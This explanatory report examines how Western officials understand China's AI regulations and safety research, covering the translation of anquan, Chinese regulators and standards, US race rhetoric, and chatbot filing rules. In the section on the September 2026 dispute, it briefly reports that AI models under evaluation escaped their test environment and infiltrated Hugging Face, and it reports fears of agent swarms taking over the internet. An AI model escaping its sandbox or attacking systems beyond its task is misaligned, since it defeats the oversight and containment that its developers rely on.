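# How well Western policymakers understand China's AI rules and AI safety research

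## What do "AI governance" and "AI safety" mean in China, and who decides?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions that a country uses to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, counts China's rules among the world's first binding national regulations on AI. They have covered recommendation algorithms (the software that picks what a user sees next) since 2021; synthetic images, audio and video since 2022; and chatbots since 2023.

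Officials, legislators and their advisers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom base some of their arguments about their own AI policy on what they believe about China's. Some believe that China does not really regulate AI, others that it regulates only to censor, and others that Beijing now shares Western fears about the most advanced systems. These beliefs cannot all be true, and checking them means reading Chinese documents, mostly in translation. One word in those documents causes particular difficulty.

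### The word *anquan*

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. A Chinese official can use *anquan* without choosing between the two meanings, but a translator has to pick one English word, and the English reader sees only that word.

Take a sentence from the resolution of the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, prints the Chinese beside the official English:

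> 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。

*Anquan* occurs twice here. The official English translates it as "security" in the first half, which is about strengthening "the cybersecurity system", and as "safety" in the second, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese also allows the second half to be translated as "establish a system for overseeing AI security". A Western official who reads "safety" will picture inspectors checking whether a model malfunctions, harms its users or escapes human control. "Security" suggests guarding networks, data and the political order against hostile people who have AI.

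In an interview with the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, one analyst took the phrase to mean public safety, not control of content, because it appears in a passage on public security and public safety. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, adds that the Party's own study guide to the resolution groups AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, which is broad enough to cover both "safety" and "security". But a later China Media Project article says that in the standard chatbot makers must work with, the same phrase covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Each reading fits the document it concerns, and the surrounding text and the issuing body usually show which meaning is intended.

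Translators have to decide whether the same Chinese term means "safety", "security" or both. In a note to DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the translators explain that they wrote "security" where the text was about cyberattacks, data or social stability, "safety" where it came closer to the international research field of that name, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. Other translators choose differently, which can create a false impression of a trend. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) translates the term in its title as "security", while ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both words. Someone who read only the English titles might conclude that Chinese experts had become interested in safety in the years between.

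News coverage has the same weakness. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) presented him as a security chief worried about "hostile forces" and deepfakes. The English version in the state newspaper China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), had a headline that could equally have described a European regulator's proposal.

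### What Western officials mean by AI safety

Western officials who speak of AI safety often have frontier AI in mind, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm. This harm could come from misuse, when someone uses a model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

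"Control" is almost as ambiguous as *anquan*. Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under human control, and Channing Lee (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asks in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* whose control that would be. Lee thinks the Party's immediate concern is its own command over information, data and social order. American researchers who talk about control are more likely to mean that someone can still switch the system off. Chinese texts also use the word in the researchers' sense. The 2023 model law that DigiChina published would require that humans can always supervise and control AI, and Lee notes that the CAC's latest governance framework recognises loss-of-control risks. But a call for "human control" in a speech is not by itself evidence that the speaker agrees with Western researchers about what might go wrong.

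### Who can do what

The Party centre (Xi, the Politburo and the Central Committee) decides what counts as a problem. Sheehan argued in 2023 that outsiders overstate Xi's role beyond that, because Xi set broad goals while ministries, think tanks and professors supplied the content. That account now needs some updating, because the top leadership is paying more attention to AI. Xi talked about AI risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, he also attended the country's biggest AI conference for the first time in July 2026, though neither event shows him drafting rules.

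The National People's Congress passes laws in the strict sense, and the State Council, roughly a cabinet, prepares many of the bills.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and public AI services, matters most to a company launching a chatbot. According to Sheehan, the CAC raises an issue with the Party leadership and, once the leadership approves, drafts a rule with help from experts borrowed from other ministries' think tanks. It then brings those ministries in as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in enforcement. The CAC also runs filing, the procedure by which a company registers an algorithm or AI service and submits it for assessment, which is required for a legal public launch.

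TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and writes most of the AI safety standards. Early in 2026 it set up a working group for these standards, which *AI Safety in China* interprets as a sign that they are becoming a higher priority. TC260 cannot fine anyone, and its influence comes from the CAC's use of its documents.

Lee divides the larger ministries into those that want "control" and those that want "speed". Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, on the control side. The security ministry's public role in AI policy consists mainly of warnings like Chen's. Lee's speed side includes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The NDRC and MIIT carry out much of "AI+",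 a State Council programme that aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The division is useful but imprecise, as Lee concedes. MIIT co-signed the CAC's labelling rules, and in April 2026 it and nine other bodies issued the final measures on ethics review of AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Anyone who associates MIIT only with "speed" and stops reading what it publishes will miss rules.

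The Ministry of Science and Technology had earlier been responsible for research ethics. Sheehan thought in 2023 that it might gain influence as regulators turned from online content to the underlying models. Three years later, Lee places it in a small community concerned with frontier risks, with far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT. Its experts help the CAC with policy. CAICT also tests models, and in February 2026 it extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. It has no power to block a model that does badly.

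Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) has as its main theme the separation of expertise from authority. It finds that China still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models. It finds much the same in the United States, where the government's best model testers work in a centre that cannot license or block anything. So a Western official who asks for "the Chinese regulator of frontier AI" will not find one, and the United States has no such office either.

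### Which documents count

A foreign reader can find a Chinese text to support almost any claim about Chinese policy, so it is useful to know what each text can require anyone to do. The table lists these texts roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of document | Example | Can an authority enforce it against a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025 | Yes |
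| Departmental measure | Provisions on recommendation algorithms, 2021, from the CAC and three other bodies | Yes |
| National standard | TC260's basic safety requirements for generative AI | Not directly, but it shapes what regulators ask for in a filing |
| Party resolution or state plan | Third Plenum resolution, 2024 | No; it directs officials |
| Guidance | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, since revised twice | No |
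| Leader's speech | Xi at the Politburo study session, April 2025 | No; it directs officials |
| Article in an official Party-run journal | Chen Yixin's essay in the CAC's magazine, September 2026 | No |
| Expert draft | The scholars' model AI law, 2023 | No |
| Newspaper comment | China Daily on an American call to slow AI down, September 2026 | No |

A high-ranking law does not necessarily impose strong requirements. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, but *AI Safety in China* points out that it belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote: research, computing power, better ethics guidelines, and more risk monitoring. The older provisions on recommendation algorithms rank lower but give companies more to comply with.

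Most national standards are voluntary on paper, but companies follow TC260's documents when they assess their own services for a filing, so the parts used in those assessments have practical force. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the generative AI standard from a Georgetown University research centre, expresses doubt that anyone can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese firms compete so hard and update models so fast. That doubt seems reasonable for provisions that a regulator cannot easily check at launch.

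A speech by Xi doesn't legally bind companies, but it is better evidence of where policy will go than most standards are. AI Safety in China noted that the account of the April 2025 session mentioned technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, whereas the Third Plenum had mentioned only "oversight systems". Much the same wording appeared a year later in the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Such plans shape budgets and regulatory agendas. A phrase repeated in this way deserves more attention than one that appears once, in guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes a broadly similar view of the AI Safety Governance Framework, treating it as evidence of how the policy community thinks and a possible preview of standards.

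Ng's talk gives an example of why a document's rank matters. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 told AI providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority, but the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks. Later that year, the non-binding Framework discussed them at length. Someone could therefore quote the February document or the Framework accurately without realizing that the draft standard had left those warnings out.

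Expert drafts are easy to overrate, partly because they have chapters and numbered articles, as laws do. The English edition of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* opens with a translators' note describing it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law" that has circulated among legal scholars. The Chinese title marks the text as a suggestion by scholars, and no ministry backs it, but a hurried reader of the English note may take "proposed" to mean that the government proposed it.

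A China Daily editorial called the September 2026 slowdown proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in her podcast with Polk, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that such replies look more dismissive than the policy behind them. In her view, Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Readers could not have learned this from the editorial alone. Lee reports that the foreign ministry also dismissed the proposal, as "fearmongering", and a ministry's response is better evidence of Beijing's position than an editorial.

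### What it would mean to understand this correctly

Any Western claim about Chinese AI policy can be judged by whether its facts are right, whether it gives each document its proper weight, and whether predictions drawn from it hold. All three tests can be applied to claims about China's long-promised general AI law.

China had no comprehensive AI law as of November 2026. In May, Zhang (2026) reported in a Hong Kong newspaper that China had confirmed "for the first time" that it was drafting one. The word "comprehensive" may have been new, but the State Council had already listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then removed it in 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025).

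The May report is weakest on how much weight to give its source, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, which is translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan's preface includes a promise to accelerate "comprehensive legislation", which could mean one law or several. The body of the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature, on subjects from water to customs, but none on AI. Two months earlier, the legislature's standing committee had promised only further research on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). Concordia AI's analysts had concluded from that wording that a single AI law was not imminent and that more AI clauses in existing laws were likelier.

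Predicting China's AI rules is harder than describing them, and even well-informed analysts get it wrong. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that a draft AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. No draft appeared in that period, but this is weak evidence that he misunderstood China, because the government had put the law on its list of planned legislation and later removed it. He also expected China to keep issuing narrow rules for particular uses of AI, and it has. Ng did somewhat better in 2024 by giving weight to a speech in which a senior official of the legislature seemed to prefer local trials and flexible use of existing rules.

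On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that the commission was speeding up AI legislation and would write safety standards for the whole life of a model, from development to operation, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese-language report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. Going by the past three years, the standards are more likely to appear than the law. A sign of progress on the law would be an AI bill among the drafts that the State Council schedules for submission.

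## What do Western policymakers say about China's AI rules and safety work?

Western politicians usually bring up China's AI policy in half a sentence, to support an argument about an American bill, an export licence or an international agreement. Knowing who made such a claim, when, and what they wanted makes it easier to test later.

### The race argument

The idea that the United States is racing China to advanced AI has persisted through a change of government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, AI that matches human experts across most fields. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites this recommendation alongside the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title.

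The Biden administration said less about a race in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints a passage from the news column Behind the Curtain, whose reporters recalled that Biden's senior officials were much blunter in private. The reporters wrote that the point of every move on AI was "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". They were paraphrasing background conversations, and no official is named as the source.

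People who accept that there is an AI race with China favor very different policies. Some want tighter export controls. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

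Other policymakers want fewer AI rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who said that America should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's "AI czar" until May 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In a June 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and could lose the race if an agency vetted AI the way the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. He preferred a single federal rulebook to a patchwork of state laws.

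At a hearing the same month, senators from both parties drew nearly the opposite conclusion, warning that America could lose its edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards around AI, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

So you can't predict how politicians will vote from their belief in the race. The argument for deregulation also assumes that China has fewer rules or finds them easier to comply with, since otherwise rules should slow China down too. Cruz made his comparison with Europe, so it's unclear what he thought China's own rules required.

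### The September 2026 dispute

OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

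Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

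"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean a halt. Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed to get there in steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
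3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step is mostly about China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. But Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

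Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei within hours. David Sacks's first response was "go ahead". He wrote on X that the companies could slow down without any new law if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous, and that demanding regulation as a condition would look like blackmail. He added that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to the text reproduced in ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

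Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed an emergency session of Congress and told CNN on 13 September that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The next day, Trump posted about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative site. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, he said that China had made clear it would "not stand in the way" of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings*.

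Many politicians who also worried about China disagreed with him. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on both the testing of frontier models and Chinese access to chips. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, wanted the special session that Johnson opposed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, rejected the trade-off between AI safety and the race with China in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race to China* (2026).

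The House had four legislative days left before the midterm campaign, and no AI bill was close to becoming law. Instead, Trump signed a voluntary accord that month with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as centred on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

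In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in November and welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but still insisted on export controls. He also called a full stop infeasible, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

He and his opponents both doubted that Beijing would slow down merely because Washington did. They disagreed about whether that doubt was a reason to negotiate while keeping a lead, or a reason not to restrict American companies at all.

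### "We don't have trust and we can't verify"

David Sacks made the fullest official case that an agreement with China was hopeless. He said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. He told CBS that if American companies paused, the Chinese would "race ahead" and were "not going to stop" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also told Fox that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word, unlike the Soviet Union in the Cold War: "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

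A Chinese refusal should have left a record, but AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), which reports the Fox remarks, doesn't identify a Chinese statement that Sacks had in mind. It does report that Chinese officials said after a summit in May that the two countries had agreed to pursue dialogue on AI. It also reports that little had happened since.

Sacks had sounded more hopeful that month. Before the summit, he said that some things "may be in our common interest", and he thought an agreement on cyber standards was possible, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He cited the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons systems. None of this quite contradicts what he said in September, since agreeing on cyber standards would require far less of China than slowing its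 best laboratories.

AI commitments are hard to verify, whatever one thinks of Beijing. The New Indian Express column compares AI with older arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei's answer is to have evaluators inside each company, which he calls the key step for making any commitment verifiable. This would help with China only if Chinese laboratories let the evaluators in.

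In September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, thought cooperation with China was unlikely but worth trying. It saw signs of an opening for talks on loss of control of AI, and argued that the US and Chinese governments should begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

The same column describes a mathematical model of the race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four quantities: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control (which can exceed the value of winning), and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. These quantities determine whether both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower tries to catch up.

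The columnist argues that Amodei's essay assumes the last of these cases and proposes cutting off the follower's chips in response. In the model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. The model is too simple to settle the policy, but if it is even roughly right, American officials need to know how dangerous Chinese leaders think loss of control would be. Trump said that September, "Whoever wins AI wins", which leaves out that question because it assumes winning is safe.

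### Is China trying to build AGI?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't do so unless China does, and that China won't.

All of this depends on the third step, and people in Washington have held two incompatible beliefs about it. One is that China is racing to AGI and would use it to dominate. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher whom Thompson interviewed, paraphrases Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if America loses AI to China, it's all over. Sheehan thinks each country has reason to fear slowing down alone, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the winner-takes-all view to many American policymakers and think tanks.

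The opposing view is that China isn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and companies are not putting serious money and computing power into building a machine smarter than human experts. Thompson says that several AI experts long insisted on this, and links to an interview with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Thompson thinks these experts are becoming less certain, because in a leaked transcript from May 2026 the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek expresses a commitment to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for saying so.

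If the second view is right, the four-step argument is doubtful, because China might well refuse to slow down and still not be working toward the machine described in the first step. Some scholars object to the racing view more strongly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

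### Whom does China's AI policy protect?

Samm Sacks studies China at the think tank New America and at Johns Hopkins University. In November 2026 she wrote in the Financial Times that she often hears Western commentators say American safety researchers want to protect humanity, while China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. In the essay's Arabic edition, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (Sacks 2026), she adds that people use this view as a pretext for obstructing new guardrails in the United States.

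She names none of these commentators, so their belief is reported here second-hand, by someone who rejects it. She agrees that Party control and censorship are central to China's AI rules, but not that the rules are about nothing else. In terms of *anquan*, the belief is that Chinese officials mean only the security of the regime when they use the word about AI.

Anthropic has published a milder view under its own name, writing in a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. Someone could agree with that judgement about who should hold the technology and still think Chinese safety research is sincere. Anthropic wants to deny China computing power and also wants more regulation at home, so distrust of the Party does not always go with opposition to regulation.

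In December 2025, the scientific journal Nature published a commentary titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the commentary argued that China's commitment to regulation suits it to lead internationally, and that other governments "should get on board" with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed in July 2025. China launched the organization a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan.

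Lingua Sinica, a newsletter of the China Media Project, replied that one should judge a country's AI governance by how its models behave. It reported that its staff had easily gotten Chinese chatbots to give instructions for making weapons and drugs. The disagreement is therefore partly over whether "leading" means having the most rules or the safest models.

The table sets out what each belief would require to be true of China.

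| Belief | Who, and when | Policy it supported | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| American regulation would hand China the lead | David Sacks, June 2026; Johnson and Trump, September 2026 | No licensing agency, no emergency law | China has fewer rules, or its rules slow its companies less |
| China has rejected a slowdown, and nobody could check its promises | David Sacks, September 2026 | Voluntary restraint by American companies, no treaty | Beijing has refused, and outsiders have no way to inspect its laboratories |
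| China protects only the Party | Unnamed commentators, according to Samm Sacks, November 2026 | Blocking new American guardrails | Chinese rules and research deal with political control and little else |
| China leads the world in AI governance | Nature commentary, December 2025 | Joining the Chinese-led organisation | The rules work in practice, on dangers that other countries share |
| China is racing to AGI | U.S.-China Commission, 2024 | A "Manhattan Project-like program" | The state or the companies are spending on AGI as a goal |
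| China does not believe in AGI | Dean Ball and other experts, before 2026 | No single policy | They are spending on something else |

### How much do these policymakers know?

Quotations are poor evidence of what policymakers know. They record what someone was willing to say to a particular audience in support of a particular policy, but not whether the speaker believed it or how many colleagues agreed. An official could say "China won't stop" after reading every TC260 standard or without ever having heard of TC260. The remarks from Trump, Johnson and David Sacks mention no Chinese rule. The speakers might not know the rules, or they might only have thought that filing procedures wouldn't interest a television audience.

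Existing research on what policymakers think about AI doesn't measure their views on China's AI rules or safety work. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Both studies surveyed local officials, who don't negotiate with Beijing or write export controls.

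*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the closest thing to a content analysis of Congress. It covers six Senate Judiciary hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with some 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, and sorts the statements into themes to identify the understandings of AI that participants shared. This method could show which stories about China circulate in hearings, but not whether a senator who repeats one knows what Chinese law says.

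Evidence from Washington also doesn't establish what policymakers in Brussels or London think. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on European AI governance in two rounds. Of the risks to democratic societies, 55% of the panel were especially concerned about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation. Panellists also saw a need for international governance as geopolitical competition grows. These are experts' concerns about Europe's own choices, and they don't show what EU officials believe about China's.

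None of these studies tests whether a policymaker can describe a single Chinese rule. A simple test would ask legislators and their staff whether a Chinese company must go through a filing before it launches a chatbot, whether China has a general AI law, and whether any official Chinese document discusses loss of control. Thompson offers only an anecdote, about people around the AI industry rather than officials. He says he has lost count of how many told him they were not experts on China and then cited China to defend America's AI strategy.

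## What must a company do before it offers an AI service in China?

A company must complete a filing with the CAC before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. China therefore already vets public chatbots before launch, as David Sacks feared an American agency might. He compared such vetting to the approval of medicines, but the Chinese procedure is less rigorous than that, because the company does most of the testing itself and the tests mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers.

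By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had completed registration, a lighter procedure for applications built on a model that someone else has already filed.

China has no general AI law. The CAC and other ministries have regulated one technology at a time, and each new set of measures adds to the older ones, so a single chatbot may have to comply with four or five sets.

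### Five sets of rules

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and bind companies that use algorithms to push content to users in mainland China, as news feeds and short-video apps do. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), also lists search results, online shopping and software that makes scheduling decisions. Companies must let users switch off personalisation, and shops may not use data on customers' habits to charge some of them unreasonably higher prices.

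Sheehan mentions some less familiar duties. Platforms must manually adjust their lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities, and they owe an explanation to any user whose interests an algorithm has seriously affected. The provisions also protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Their most important contribution to later AI rules was the algorithm registry. Developers report how they trained an algorithm and on which datasets, and they submit a security self-assessment. The public can see a shortened version of each entry.

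The next rules, the "deep synthesis" provisions, took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. They apply to both the company that offers the service to the public and the company that supplies its technology. Both must file with the registry if the service could influence public opinion. Content that might mislead people needs a conspicuous label. Users must register under their real names, and the service must prompt them to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit.

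China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public, including through a programming interface. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content. Providers must get their training data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal basis for using any personal information in it. They must also uphold "Core Socialist Values", take steps against discrimination, and keep what users type confidential. Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also need a security assessment and a regulatory filing.

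China issued separate measures on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They require a visible notice on the content and a hidden label in the file's metadata, so that other platforms can recognise the file after someone crops out the notice. *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review on the legal commentary website Mondaq, reports that the Shanghai office of the CAC helped set up an alliance in which more than 30 companies check that they can read each other's hidden labels.

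The newest measures date from April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover human-like chatbots, meaning services that imitate a personality in order to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer-service bots, work assistants and tutoring tools fall outside. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the text article by article:

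- A provider may not offer a minor a virtual partner or a virtual family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- When users show signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI, and tell them how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
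- The provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and another on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

App stores must check an app's assessment and filing before they list it, which gives the CAC a way to stop a small developer that it might otherwise never notice.

### From draft to final text

The 2023 generative AI measures became noticeably easier to comply with between the April draft and the final version in July. The CAC published the draft alone, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The draft would have required providers to ensure that their training data and output were both "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for a chatbot.

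The final text requires less than the draft, though it keeps the filing requirement. Article 7 requires "effective measures" to increase the truth and accuracy of training data, and Article 4 has a similar clause on the accuracy and reliability of the model's output. A company can take effective measures and still have a chatbot that makes things up. Han Kun (2023) compared the two texts that July and found that the final one was substantially revised after public comments, with more tolerance for immature services and more encouragement of the technology.

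The CAC issued the final version with six other central regulators, including the NDRC and the science ministry, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The NDRC's job is economic growth, so its involvement may help explain the softening, but it is hard to tell from the text who asked for which change.

China also loosened its rules on human-like chatbots after the draft stage, but made part of them stricter. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI and would have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. According to AI Safety in China, the final version narrowed the scope and replaced the human takeover with a looser duty to intervene. But it also added the ban on virtual partners for minors.

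English readers often see Chinese drafts quickly, but corrections are less likely to reach them. A Western official who quotes the April 2023 draft as Chinese law is describing a duty that Chinese companies do not have.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou, Lantern, has trained its own language model and wants to release a general chatbot in Chinese and English.

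Lantern first has to work out which procedure applies. If it had only connected an app to a model that Alibaba had already filed, it would just need to register with the local cyberspace office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide for companies, warns that many companies overlook this registration because they assume the model maker's filing covers their own product. Writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a library of documents, does not normally change the procedure. Substantial retraining can, but no published rule sets a threshold. Lantern needs the full filing, as does any company that downloads an open-weight model nobody has filed and offers it to the public from its own servers.

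The company then assesses itself against TC260's national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. These are the standard's main pass marks, from CSET's translation.

| What Lantern checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random; size left open | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
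| Training data, by software | At least 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by software | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

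The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the standard's main text. The other figures come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

**Training data.** A "source" can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If Lantern samples 1,000 posts from a web forum and finds 60 that are illegal or unhealthy, it may not collect data from the forum. If it finds 40, it may collect the data, but it must sample again afterwards and filter everything before training. Lantern also needs a licence, contract or collection record for each kind of data. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

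The people who label Lantern's data must be trained and examined, and nobody may review their own labelling. When the labels are meant to make the model safer, a reviewer must approve every item.

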